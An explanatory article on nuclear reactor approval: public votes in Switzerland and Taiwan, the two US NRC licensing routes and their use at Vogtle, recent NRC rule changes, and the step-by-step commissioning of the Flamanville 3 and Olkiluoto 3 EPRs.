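In May 2017, 58% of Swiss voters accepted an energy law that forbids general licences for new nuclear power stations. The ban took effect in 2018. The general licence is the first permission stage, so no applicant can proceed, however safe the design. Existing reactors may run for as long as ENSI, the nuclear safety regulator, considers them safe. Voters had rejected fixed closing dates for these reactors six months before the 2017 vote.

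In August 2025 the government sent parliament a bill to lift the ban, in response to a popular initiative that would amend the constitution to allow all climate-friendly forms of electricity generation. Lifting the ban would only allow companies to apply for general licences again. Opponents could demand a referendum on the change in the law and another on each licence.

### Maanshan: a vote on an existing plant

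Taiwan's last operating reactor, at the Maanshan power station, shut down in May 2025 when its 40-year licence expired. Parliament had just changed the law to allow extensions, and the opposition parties, which held the majority, called a referendum for 23 August. The question was whether Maanshan should continue operating once the competent authority had confirmed there were no safety concerns.

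About 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, a majority of 74%, but the proposal failed. Taiwanese law requires the yes votes to outnumber the no votes and to reach a quarter of eligible voters, which was about 5 million. Turnout was 29.5%. With the same split, a turnout of about 34% would have been enough. Under such a rule, if the yes votes fall short of a quarter of eligible voters, opponents who stay at home have the same effect as those who vote no.

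The referendum left Maanshan's future undecided. President Lai Ching-te left open a return to nuclear power if the technology became safer, and in November 2025 the economics ministry accepted the state utility Taipower's assessment that a restart was feasible. The failed referendum had neither authorised nor banned a restart, so the government could continue preparing for one.

### The case for and against an early vote

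Supporters of an early political decision argue that it gives a project legitimacy that a regulator cannot supply. A community that could have refused the plant has less reason to feel that outsiders imposed it. Investors also learn the decision while they can still withdraw at low cost. When the Finnish parliament refused a reactor in 1993, the applicants lost only what they had spent preparing the project, whereas the owners of Zwentendorf lost a power station they had already built.

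Critics reply that the vote comes when the least evidence is available. In 2002 and 2010 Finnish legislators approved projects before the companies had chosen reactors, based on a safety assessment that could establish only that there was no known obstacle. Early approval also gives investors limited protection. It temporarily removes one ground for refusal, but a later government can still withhold a licence or let a deadline pass, and an accident or war can change public opinion. Early refusal is equally open to revision. Finland reversed its 1993 refusal within nine years, and the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban eight years after the vote.

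The effect of a parliamentary approval depends on how specific it is. Finland's 2010 approval was tied to certain reactor designs, so Fennovoima had to return to parliament when it chose a Russian one, and legislators could reconsider a project that had changed in ways that mattered to them. The general approval that Finland is introducing will remain valid if the design changes, but it commits its supporters to less, since they can later say they never agreed to the particular reactor or site. A state that wants its approval to last and also to reflect consent to the actual project could list the facts on which the approval rests, such as the main owner, the supplier's country and the site, and require a new decision only if one of them changes.

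### Telling a political decision from a safety decision

Politicians sometimes prefer to present a political choice as a technical one, because technical decisions are harder to argue with. The most useful test of whether a refusal is really about safety is whether the company could do anything to change it. A genuine safety refusal is based on a deficiency in the plant, the site or the organisation, which the company can in principle correct before applying again. The regulator should also have published its reasoning and should treat similar plants alike.

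Days after the Fukushima accident, the German state of Hesse ordered the Biblis nuclear plant to shut for three months, as part of a federal policy covering the country's oldest reactors. Hesse used a legal power intended for dangerous or unlawful conditions at a plant, but it identified no new defect at Biblis and did not require any repair as a condition for restarting. In 2013 the state's higher administrative court ruled the order unlawful because Hesse had not heard the operator first and because the legal conditions for using the power were not met.

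The timing of a permitting decision is weak evidence that it was political. A regulator may act soon after an accident elsewhere because the accident exposed a fault that its own plants share, and a sound safety finding may happen to suit the government in power. Local consent to reactor restarts in Japan is also hard to classify as a political or a safety decision, since governors often cite both safety and public feeling.

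A political decision about safety can also be presented as an economic one. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, so a state ban on safety grounds would have been invalid. California defended its law as protection against the cost of plants that might have to close for lack of waste storage. In 1983 the US Supreme Court accepted that economic purpose and declined to investigate the legislators' true motive.

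## Licensing a US reactor in one step or two

In the United States, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can make the main public decision on a reactor at either of two times. Under Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, a company obtains a construction permit, builds most of the plant and then needs an operating licence. Under Part 52, which the NRC added in 1989, the company obtains a single combined licence before building and must later show that the finished plant matches the one the NRC approved.

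The two-step route lets a company start with an unfinished design, but the second decision comes after the company has spent most of the money. A combined licence brings that decision forward, but the company must first complete nearly all of the design and then build what the licence describes. At Vogtle in Georgia, the only American plant completed under Part 52 so far, keeping to the licence took a great deal of work.

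### Part 50: a permit, then a licence

An applicant for a construction permit submits an environmental assessment and a safety analysis report, which describes the proposed reactor and site and analyzes hypothetical accidents. NRC staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, they formally accept it and open a case ("docket" it). According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, they then examine matters such as the site's geology and population, the plant's response to accidents, the applicant's technical qualifications and the emergency plans. The Atomic Energy Act requires a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit, even if nobody opposes it.

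The design at this stage is preliminary. The applicant must describe the main features, identify the safety questions that need more research, and give reasonable assurance that it will answer them before construction ends. The permit allows building to start, but it does not approve the safety of any particular feature unless the applicant asks for that. The applicant can therefore change many details as it builds without going back to the NRC each time, but it bears the risk that the NRC will not accept the result.

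For the operating licence, the company submits a final safety analysis report with the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures. NRC staff then carry out a second review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, has traditionally advised the commissioners at both stages. People whose interests the licence might affect can request a hearing, which is not automatic at this stage.

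Investors worry most about the timing of the second hearing, because opponents can contest a plant when it is almost ready to run. If the plant has cost $10 billion, each idle year adds $600 million in interest at 6%. A delayed plant may also never go into service, as happened with Shoreham in New York.

### What Part 52 settles in advance

Part 52 divides the questions about a new plant into separate approvals, most of which a company can obtain long before it orders anything.

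An early site permit settles whether a site is suitable before anyone has chosen a reactor. The applicant supplies earthquake and flood data, projects the local population, and sets upper limits on the number of reactors, their power and their discharges. Any design within those limits can then use the site. The permit lasts 10 to 20 years and is renewable.

A design certification approves a standard reactor for use at any suitable site. The developer must submit an essentially complete design, apart from site-specific features. The NRC issues the certification as a regulation, which makes it hard to reopen. The NRC can change a certified design only if the design failed to meet the rules in force when it was certified, or if the change is needed for adequate protection of the public.

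The combined licence brings these approvals together for one plant. An applicant can rely on an existing site permit and certified design, and opponents cannot reargue the issues those approvals resolved. The application must contain essentially the same information as one for an operating licence under Part 50, and the law again requires a hearing. After the NRC issues the licence, the main remaining question is whether the company will build the plant it described.

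### Writing and closing an ITAAC

The combined licence includes a fixed list of checks called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). By law, the list must be necessary and sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to its licence and the regulations. Most of the checks come from the certified design, and the rest concern the site.

Each ITAAC has three parts. The example below comes from the AP1000, the Westinghouse design used at Vogtle. It concerns the reactor coolant system, which carries water through the core. Section III of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code sets rules for nuclear components.

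| Part of the ITAAC | Content |
|---|---|
| Design commitment | The system's ASME Section III components retain their pressure boundary integrity at their design pressure |
| Inspection, test or analysis | A hydrostatic test of the components for which Section III requires one |
| Acceptance criterion | A report exists and concludes that the test results conform with Section III |

In a hydrostatic test, engineers fill a component with water and pressurize it to see whether it holds. The acceptance criterion requires a report with a stated conclusion, so the NRC can check that the criterion is met without repeating the test. The company keeps the detailed evidence in its files, where inspectors can examine it.

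After completing an ITAAC, the company sends the NRC a closure notification explaining what it did and why the result meets the criterion. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, a template for recording the final decision, describes the review. The company cannot simply state that it carried out the test. The reviewer checks that the ITAAC in the notification matches the current licence word for word and that the company performed every type of activity required. If the ITAAC calls for an inspection and an analysis, the NRC rejects a notification that describes only an inspection.

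The company has to account for every ITAAC, and NRC staff read every closure notification. A well-written notification could still describe a badly performed test, so inspectors check a selected sample of the ITAAC themselves and compare some notifications with the records behind them. They also examine the company's quality assurance and its suppliers.

Later events can undermine a completed ITAAC, for example if the company replaces a valve after testing it or finds a mistake in its original notification. If new information materially changes the basis for closure, the company must explain why the plant still meets the criterion, and may have to repeat the test. Under industry guidance, the company has seven days from discovery to alert the NRC, or 24 hours if it has already declared all ITAAC complete. The NRC's resident inspectors also read the company's records of faults and repairs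 every day.

### The finding that allows fuel loading

At least 225 days before planned fuel loading, the company must explain how it will complete every ITAAC still open. This information helps members of the public decide whether to request a hearing. The NRC announces the intended operation at least 180 days before fuel loading. Anyone who requests a hearing must show that the company has not met, or will not meet, one of the acceptance criteria. They cannot use this hearing to argue that the approved design was unsafe from the start. If the NRC grants a hearing, it can still let the plant operate in the meantime.

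Once the company has closed the last item, it sends an "All ITAAC Complete" notification. The NRC then decides whether the plant meets all the acceptance criteria. A favourable decision is called the 103(g) finding, after section 52.103(g) of the regulations, and the company may not load fuel without it. In 2013 the commissioners delegated the finding to NRC staff.

The finding leaves less room for judgement than a decision on an operating licence, because the NRC fixed the criteria years earlier. The NRC keeps its general power to intervene if it discovers a danger that the ITAAC do not cover. After the finding, the ITAAC are no longer requirements, and the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating limits, take effect.

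### Vogtle 3 and 4

Southern Nuclear already had an early site permit for Vogtle when it received combined licences for two AP1000 reactors there in February 2012. Roberts, giving the company's account in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, reports that the Unit 3 licence began with 875 ITAAC and that amendments reduced the number to 398.

Southern Nuclear made the reduction by merging related ITAAC and removing some that duplicated others, so it did not skip more than half of the checks. It did this chiefly because each notification had to pass through several internal reviews. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) pointed out that the company could have submitted several notifications together without merging anything. Merging also made some ITAAC so large that they stayed open until the end of construction, although the company had finished parts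 of the work years earlier.

Southern Nuclear declared the Unit 3 list complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC made its first 103(g) finding five days later. The same step took eight days for Unit 4 in July 2023. The NRC concluded that Part 52 had achieved one of its aims, to stop finished plants sitting idle while their owners waited for permission to operate.

That conclusion is fair, but the week between notification and finding came at the end of a review that had lasted more than ten years. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024), a set of slides on the same project, gives direct inspection time as about 34,400 hours for Unit 3 and 19,100 for Unit 4. The NRC had estimated 35,000 hours for each. Unit 4 needed 44% fewer hours than Unit 3, which suggests that repetition saved inspectors time, as at Hinkley Point C.

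The NRC also concluded, in assessing its own performance, that it had not unnecessarily delayed construction, but who delayed Vogtle is still disputed.

A project with a combined licence can still fail in other ways. In March 2012 the NRC licensed two more AP1000 reactors at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina. The owner stopped building them in July 2017 and later gave up the licences.

### The price of deciding early

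Under a detailed licence, some ordinary construction changes need formal approval from the NRC. The AP1000 certification divides its design information into tiers. Tier 1 contains the most important commitments, including the ITAAC, and a company that departs from it needs both a licence amendment and an exemption from the certification rule. Tier 2 contains supporting detail, much of which the company can change without NRC approval after checking the effect on safety. The company does need approval before changing Tier 2 items marked with an asterisk.

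Across both Vogtle units, the NRC counted 195 licence amendment requests, nine exemptions and 18 approved alternatives to engineering codes. That is about one amendment request every three weeks between the licence and the Unit 4 finding. Roberts calculated that the NRC took an average of 223 days to decide a request, with a median of 184 days.

Those figures do not measure lost construction time, because the NRC almost always answered by the date Southern Nuclear had requested, and a special procedure let the company go ahead with some changed work at its own risk while it waited. But the company had to notice the need for a change about six months ahead, or build without knowing whether the NRC would agree.

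Even a small repair could require a licence amendment. During startup testing of Unit 3 in early 2023, Southern Nuclear found a vibrating pipe in the cooling system and needed to change the licence to brace it. The ITAAC no longer applied because the unit already had its 103(g) finding, but the company still had to follow the rules for changing the approved design.

Other amendments resulted from the wording of the ITAAC. One test of the accumulators, tanks that inject water into the reactor in an emergency, specified nitrogen as the pressurising gas. The plant's nitrogen system was not ready, so Southern Nuclear wanted to use compressed air. This was technically acceptable, but the company still needed an amendment and an exemption.

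Another ITAAC required an inspection of the protective sheaths on certain temperature-sensor cables in their final position. Workers could install the sensors only after loading fuel, but the company could not load fuel until it had closed the ITAAC. The NRC amended the requirement in 52 days, the fastest review of any Vogtle amendment in Roberts' figures.

Exact numerical requirements also caused trouble. The paint inside the containment building had to have a dry density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. Inspectors found that one batch measured 99.88. The company had to write a report justifying the use of that batch, and the NRC had to review the report.

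Vague wording caused a different kind of dispute. Southern Nuclear thought it could satisfy an ITAAC on site access by inspecting the arrangement of the barriers, while the NRC expected proof that the barriers worked. The company eventually tested them. Several other ITAAC required testing under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but no licence document gave values for these conditions. For one set of safety valves, a test under full operating conditions would have released the contents of a pressurised vessel into the containment building.

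The NRC recommended clearer terms, wider tolerances where safety allows, and early agreement on how the company will carry out each check. Southern Nuclear mainly asked for a faster way to handle changes with little safety significance. Both would reduce wasted effort, but more flexible criteria leave more judgement to inspectors at the end, so the company gains less certainty from settling them before construction.

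### Which route suits which project

The choice depends mainly on how much of the design is complete and how often the company expects to repeat it.

| | Part 50: two steps | Part 52: combined licence |
|---|---|---|
| Design before construction | Preliminary | Essentially complete |
| Changes while building | Company can settle many details before the second review | Departures from important parts of the licence need approval |
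| Barrier before fuel loading | Full review of the final design | Finding that the plant meets the ITAAC |
| Late hearing | Can cover safety and environmental objections to the operating licence | Covers only the acceptance criteria |
| Main risk to the company | An unfavourable decision after most of the spending | Costly changes if the design proves hard to build |

The two-step route has an advantage for a reactor that nobody has built before, because builders will probably discover problems that the designers missed, and the company can correct many of them before asking the NRC to approve the final design. A combined licence suits a standard design that several customers intend to build with few changes. Vogtle used a certified design but was the first American project to build it, so it had to meet the obligations of a standard plant without experience from earlier American projects.

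Recent developers of new reactor types have chosen the two-step process. In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a Texas plant with four gas-cooled reactors that would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical site. NRC (2026) described the permit as its third for an advanced reactor that year.

World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that the review had met its 18-month schedule. The permit does not oblige Dow to build, and the company has not yet decided whether to. In the meantime, it intends to develop the supply chain, finish the design and prepare its operating licence application, and it expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. Dow considers this approach less risky for a first-of-a-kind project because the design and equipment should be ready before it commits most of the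 money.

TerraPower, the reactor company founded by Bill Gates, is further ahead at Kemmerer in Wyoming. It is building the first Natrium reactor, which uses liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant. TerraPower began work on non-nuclear parts of the site in 2024 and received its construction permit on 9 March 2026.

The project then lost its main contractor. World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reported in September that TerraPower would seek new bids for the engineering and construction contract. TerraPower said work would continue and kept its target of starting service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*).

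Kemmerer still has no operating licence. The NRC's *Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request* (2026), dated 2 December, describes the company as being in pre-application discussions. TerraPower expects to be the first applicant to use another set of rules, Part 53. The NRC agreed to waive its review fees because the case will help it develop those rules.

### Part 53 and demonstration reactors

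The NRC wrote many of its older requirements with water-cooled reactors in mind, so developers of other types have often had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 sets safety criteria that any reactor technology can meet, and relies more on estimates of risk. Developers can still choose between one-step and two-step licensing under Part 53. TerraPower plans to combine a construction permit under the old rules with an operating licence under the new ones.

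TerraPower takes a risk by going first, because NRC staff are still writing important guidance on how to apply under Part 53 and how they will review applications. The company is building a plant before it knows in detail how the NRC will interpret the rules for its second permission. Close contact with the staff reduces that risk but cannot remove it.

In October 2026 the NRC completed a separate rule on evidence from demonstration reactors. The Department of Energy and the Department of War, the renamed defence department, can authorise some reactors outside the NRC's commercial licensing process. A developer that has tested a design under such an authorisation can now use the authorisation to help show the NRC that a commercial version will perform its safety functions. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) called the rule the first major reactor rule the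 NRC had completed under Executive Order 14300, President Trump's May 2025 order to speed up nuclear licensing.

The executive order called for the NRC to focus on new risks and not revisit those that the other departments had already addressed. The final rule, which took effect on 25 November, still requires evidence that the old authorisation applies to the new plant. The NRC explained when it issued the rule that the applicant must show how it satisfies NRC requirements and account for any change in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

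The time this saves will depend on how closely the commercial plant resembles the demonstration. A test can provide strong evidence about a fuel or cooling system that the developer reuses unchanged, but it provides less evidence about a much larger reactor or one near a city.

### Earlier hearings and a narrower expert review

At the end of October 2026, the NRC announced another rule, which addresses the long hearings that have made a second licensing step unattractive. Previously, a hearing on a disputed application began only after NRC staff had finished their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported that hearings will now begin as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts a specific objection for argument, so the hearing and the technical review can run at the same time.

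The rule creates three tracks based on the application's complexity. The NRC aims to complete most hearings in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, and it must publish a target completion date when it offers the opportunity for a hearing. The standards an applicant must meet stay the same. The rule applies only to hearing opportunities that open on or after its effective date, which is 30 days after publication.

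For companies on the two-step route, faster hearings reduce the time a finished plant might have to wait. They may be harder for opponents, who have to prepare their case before the staff have published all their conclusions. On its nuclear regulation blog, *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the shorter deadlines to require more work from participants early on.

The NRC had already changed the hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects. The commissioners traditionally used these hearings near the end of licensing to check the staff's review. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure from May. An accompanying policy puts more emphasis on early public participation, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

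In November the NRC also announced that it would narrow the work of its expert advisory committee. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported that the committee would concentrate on novel designs and other significant safety issues. A first plant such as Kemmerer should still receive close attention, while later copies may receive much less. This makes sense if the copies are alike, but somebody has to decide which differences are important enough to send to the committee.

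### The proposal to start building sooner

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to power plant licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). One part would let a company begin certain construction work once the NRC had docketed its application, without waiting for a construction permit or combined licence.

The early work would cover parts of the plant that are not significant for safety. The proposal would redefine "construction" so that the company needs prior approval for structures and equipment whose construction could affect their ability to perform a safety function. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC hopes a clearer boundary will help companies begin sooner. Other parts of the package would remove expiry dates from early site permits and lengthen licence renewals to 40 years.

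Like the ground clearance that Britain allows before a site licence, this work creates no nuclear hazard. However, docketing means only that an application is complete enough to review. The company would be spending money on a site and layout that the NRC had not yet accepted, which could make later changes more expensive. Existing American rules address a similar problem with limited work authorisations, which allow some early work but require the company to restore the site if the NRC refuses the permit.

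The comment period on the July package ended on 31 August. In September, the NRC issued another broad set of proposals, on matters such as earthquake design and control-room staffing (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). By early December, Morgan Lewis' blog listed the hearing and demonstration-data rules as final, but not the July package. Until the NRC adopts the July proposal, docketing an application does not give a company the right to start this work.

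## From fuel loading to full power

Commissioning begins with tests that involve no nuclear material and ends with the reactor at full power. The IAEA's *SSG-28 Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* recommends exposing a plant to mild conditions before harsh ones, and never relying on untested equipment to keep it safe.

In the United States, a company receives permission to load fuel, called the 103(g) finding, before it has finished safety testing. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) lists tests that the company can do only afterwards, such as closing the main steam valves against a high flow and cutting the plant off from its electrical load while it runs at full power.

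Two EPRs, Flamanville 3 in Normandy and Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, have recently completed the whole sequence. Hinkley Point C, now under construction, uses the same design. The French state company EDF operates Flamanville 3, which started 12 years late. The plant's regulator, ASN, merged with its technical adviser, IRSN, in January 2025 to form ASNR.

### Pressure and heat without fuel

In the cold tests, engineers start the pumps, fill the circuits and raise the water pressure above its normal operating level. A pipe or joint may fail and injure someone nearby, but a leak releases little energy because water barely compresses. The team can then lower the pressure and repair the fault by hand. Engineers can calculate that a sound weld will hold, but they can't calculate whether a particular weld was made soundly.

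Hot functional tests bring the plant close to its working temperature. With no fuel in the vessel, the heat comes from the coolant pumps, which gradually warm the water to about 300°C. A leak is much more dangerous at this stage because escaping water flashes into steam. Engineers check whether the pipes have room to expand, how much they vibrate and whether the instruments still work when hot. They can reverse this stage by letting the plant cool, without having to deal with contamination.

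The NRC wants these tests to last long enough for temperatures and pressures to settle, partly because badly made or installed equipment often fails early. American companies have typically allowed at least nine months for testing before fuel loading, and the NRC expects a company that plans much less to justify it. The IAEA advises against loading fuel until the company and the regulator both accept the test results.

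Those results apply only to the plant as it was when tested. The main whole-plant tests at Flamanville 3 began in 2017. According to Framatome's *Flamanville 3 is France's first generation III+ EPR*, welders then repaired the main steam and feedwater circuits from August 2020 to May 2023, and EDF began overall requalification tests in October 2023.

### Loading the fuel

Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but loading it introduces the risk that a chain reaction could start by accident while the vessel is open. Operators keep a neutron absorber in the water and count neutrons as each fuel assembly goes in. If the count differs from the prediction, the IAEA recommends that they stop loading until they know why.

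On 7 May 2024, almost three years after EDF applied, ASN's *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024) authorised fuel loading, start-up tests and later operation at Flamanville 3. EDF still needed further agreement before first criticality and before exceeding 25% and 80% of full power. Before loading fuel, it also had to check for defects that it could correct only with the vessel empty, and either fix them or justify leaving them for the time being.

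EDF finished loading the 241 assemblies on 15 May. ASN inspected the work during loading and considered it well prepared. EDF then closed the vessel and ran another round of cold and hot tests. The fuel changes how water flows through the vessel, and engineers could not check that the control rods moved properly in the core until it was in place.

EDF had to submit another file before the main circuits reached 110°C, the temperature at which French rules treat them as in service. ASN's *Principales étapes suivant la mise en service du réacteur EPR de Flamanville* explains that the file helped ASN confirm that EDF had consolidated the findings of its initial inspection of those circuits. Until criticality, EDF could still have cooled the plant, removed the fuel and sent workers back into the vessel with very little exposure to radiation.

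### First criticality

A reactor is critical when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. Physicists call this average *k*. If *k* is below 1, any chain reaction dies out. With a small neutron source near the core, detectors count neutrons at a rate roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). The count doubles when *k* rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and doubles again at 0.975. Each doubling means the operators have halved the remaining distance to criticality. They can plot the inverse of the count, which falls towards zero, to predict where criticality will occur, and take smaller steps as they approach it.

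From this point the power can rise by itself, and the fuel begins to accumulate radioactive fission products. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds but does not remove those products. The reactor still produces very little heat, so it is easy to keep cool after a shutdown.

To get this agreement, EDF had to supply the results of the tests so far, a list of those still to do, and a list of every uncorrected defect in safety equipment, with the reason for leaving it and a deadline for repairing it. EDF sent its formal request on Friday 30 August 2024. ASN agreed on Monday 2 September (ASN, 2024), and the reactor went critical the next day.

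That was quicker than expected under the authorisation, which required a request at least four working days before criticality. ASN had presumably seen most of the evidence already, because EDF had to report on the tests at least weekly and ASN had made its own spot checks. The agreement would have lapsed if a new problem had required repairs that ASN considered significant.

On 4 September the reactor shut down automatically. EDF initially suspected "an inappropriate configuration of the installation", World Energy reported, while ASN blamed human error. By 7 September, according to SpaceWar, EDF was restarting the chain reaction. ASNR's *Lettre de suite des inspections réalisées en 2025* (2025) attributed the shutdown to staff not being rigorous enough when they entered parameters into the control system after first criticality.

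The hold point before criticality could not have caught this mistake because the task came afterwards. EDF had to do similar work at 25% power, and inspectors watched it in January 2025. They found a thorough briefing, a form for tracking each change and constant contact with the control room.

### Low-power physics tests

At almost zero power, physicists compare the real core with the calculated one. For example, they measure how strongly each group of control rods suppresses the chain reaction. The safety case relies on calculated values for this, but the fuel as manufactured and loaded may differ slightly from the model. The IAEA recommends going further only if the measurements do not differ significantly from the values in the safety case.

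Some of these tests cannot be done under the normal operating rules, so a company may have to relax those rules temporarily, which adds risk. ASNR's *Lettre de suites de la campagne d'inspections de démarrage du réacteur* (2025) reports that inspectors watched rod measurements at Flamanville in September 2024 and found that EDF had good control of the measures compensating for the relaxed rules. The reactor can stop at once during these tests, and little heat remains afterwards.

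Flamanville 3 had a second automatic shutdown that month. EDF said it expected more before the reactor reached full power, according to Reuters' *France's EDF investigates second automatic shutdown at Flamanville 3 reactor*. Automatic shutdowns during start-up are not necessarily a bad sign, since they bring the reactor to a safe state, and an inspector can learn more from their causes than from their number.

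By the end of 2024, ASN had received more reports of significant safety events than it expected even from a new reactor. The vast majority of these events had human or organisational causes. France had not commissioned a power reactor since 1999, and EDF's teams were moving from running a construction site to running a nuclear plant. EDF responded by keeping its schedules more stable and identifying the risks of each operation more clearly beforehand.

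Hinkley Point C has yet to go through this change. In May 2026 ONR inspected how the company governs commissioning there and rated the arrangements Green. It also advised simplifying processes and making the routes for escalating problems clearer before the number of tests grows.

### Raising the power

Higher power brings more heat, more steam and a larger stock of fission products, which go on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A day after an EPR shuts down from a long run at full power, its fuel still gives off roughly 20 megawatts. Operators can lower the power at any time, but the plant is safe afterwards only if its cooling works.

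The company therefore raises the power in steps and runs tests at each one. The IAEA gives 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% as typical levels. The NRC asks companies with pressurised-water reactors to set their own hold points at about 25, 50 and 75%, so that designated staff can approve the results before the power is raised again. It also advises them to generate as little power as possible during these tests, since faults are easier to repair before fission products build up.

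The limit at Flamanville was 25% because different systems protect the core above that level. EDF had to show that those systems were available and that their settings were conservative. It applied on 21 January 2025 and completed its file on 29 January. ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) announced the agreement two days later.

The reactor did not pass 25% power until April. In February EDF had found that one train, or parallel set of equipment, in a backup seawater cooling system was performing poorly. It found similar deterioration in the duplicate train and took the reactor to a safe state while it investigated. The heat exchangers had clogged, which ASNR later attributed to unsuitable storage conditions. Since commissioning, EDF had preserved the system's circuits very differently from how the designers intended, so calculations based on the design would not have predicted the problem.

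On 23 May EDF disconnected the reactor from all external power to check that its diesel generators would take over. The main cooling circuit cooled unexpectedly during the test, and the operators adapted the procedure so they could still check the test criteria. EDF later explained to inspectors why the cooling was harmless and how normal procedures would have dealt with it.

For the 80% hold point, EDF had to submit a first version of its evidence after the tests at 60% and update it after those at 80%. ASNR could therefore study most of the results before deciding. According to ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025), EDF made its request on 2 December and its last addition on 11 December, and ASNR agreed on 12 December. The reactor reached full power on 14 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power*.

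EDF's three formal requests were pending for a total of 23 days in the 19 months between fuel loading and full power. ASNR judged that EDF had conducted the tests well, although the number of safety events in 2025 was still high compared with EDF's other reactors.

### Olkiluoto 3 and the cracked pumps

Olkiluoto 3 took about as long as Flamanville 3 to get from fuel loading to full power, but it took longer to reach criticality and less time to raise power after that.

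| Stage | Olkiluoto 3 | Flamanville 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading | March 2021 | May 2024 |
| First criticality | 21 December 2021 | 3 September 2024 |
| First connection to the grid | 12 March 2022 | 21 December 2024 |
| Fault found before full power | May 2022: loose material in the turbine's steam reheater | February 2025: clogged heat exchangers in a backup cooling system |
| First full power | Late September 2022 | 14 December 2025 |
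| Next major interruption | October 2022: cracked feedwater pump impellers | July 2026: shutdown for checks |
| End of the test programme | 16 April 2023, when regular operation began | 26 April 2026 |

World Nuclear News' *Finnish EPR enters regular electricity production* reports about 3,300 tests after the reactor joined the grid. The most troublesome fault was in the feedwater pumps, which send water to the steam generators. Weeks after the reactor first reached full power, TVO found cracks a few centimetres long in all four pumps' impellers, the rotating parts that drive the water.

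TVO's investigation concluded that the tests had most likely caused the cracks. *Olkiluoto 3 EPR's test production to continue* (TVO, 2022) reported that the tests had run the pumps outside their normal range and strained them more than usual. A test programme can therefore damage a plant as well as reveal its faults. The plant had already reached full power before anyone saw the cracks, so the earlier good results had not shown that the pumps were sound.

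TVO planned to resume on 27 December with about ten significant tests left. Nuclear Engineering International reported that two pumps had spare impellers and two still had cracked ones, with one of the latter two pumps as a backup. After the full-power tests, TVO intended to stop for about four weeks to inspect the pumps, and it had ordered stronger impellers. The company stated that the cracks did not affect nuclear safety, which made running with cracked impellers easier to justify than it would have been for an emergency cooling pump.

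### What makes a hold point informative

A commissioning hold point is most useful when the company has written the pass criterion before the test. Otherwise, people who want to continue can usually find a reason to call the result good enough. At Flamanville, the test procedures had to state their criteria, and the people carrying out each test had to know them beforehand. The procedures also had to allow for measurement error. If a pump must deliver at least 100 litres a second and the meter is accurate to within 3 litres, a reading of 102 is not a clear pass, because the true flow could be 99.

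The next step in power should also be small enough for the latest results to be a useful guide to it. NRC inspectors check that the company has projected its results to higher power, compared them with the predicted performance and judged it prudent to move to the next plateau. The French gap between 25% and 80% is wide by this standard, but further testing at levels in between, such as 60%, made it reasonable. A regulator can set few hold points of its own if the company stops more often to review its results.

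Finally, the plant should be able to return to a safe state if the next test goes badly. Stopping at a hold point is of little use if the plant is in more danger there than it was before. The size of a power increase is a poor guide to how easily the plant can return to safety. Going from 60% to 80% power adds a great deal of heat but changes little about how the plant shuts down. First criticality makes the fuel permanently radioactive, even though it produces almost no heat. That permanent change supports requiring a separate permission for criticality.

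### Changed criteria, merged tests and open items

Engineers sometimes have good reason to change a criterion after a disappointing result, because the original may have been stricter than safety required. The IAEA recommends that the company list, at the end of each stage, the criteria it must change because the plant cannot meet them, and that someone review and authorise each change.

At Flamanville, for example, EDF justified the backup cooling system's measured performance after the February fault by using a sea temperature that left out the warming the designers had allowed for over 60 years. This was reasonable for the first months of operation but would not have been for the life of the plant. At the end of 2025, EDF cleaned the heat exchangers more thoroughly, changed how it stored them and restored the performance the design called for.

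EDF has also asked to relax a rule before a fault occurred. It expected that a particular control rod position signal might fail during the coming cycle, so it requested a temporary change to the operating rules. Under the change, operators would no longer have to follow a set response if the signal was lost while the reactor was producing power. IRSN (2024) reviewed the request. Such a change is easy to follow because it has a request, an outside opinion and an end date. A test procedure last revised after the test result, or a "temporary" criterion with no expiry date, is more suspicious.

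Merging tests saves time but can hide faults. If engineers test a pump and a valve together, and the pump delivers too much water while the valve lets too little through, the flow may look right. Neither fault will appear until someone replaces the pump or the valve. Tests of the whole plant have to combine many systems, but they are much easier to interpret after engineers have tested each system alone. Signs of a bad merger include two test reports with the same start time and data, a planned plateau with no results, and a change in the order of tests without a safety review.

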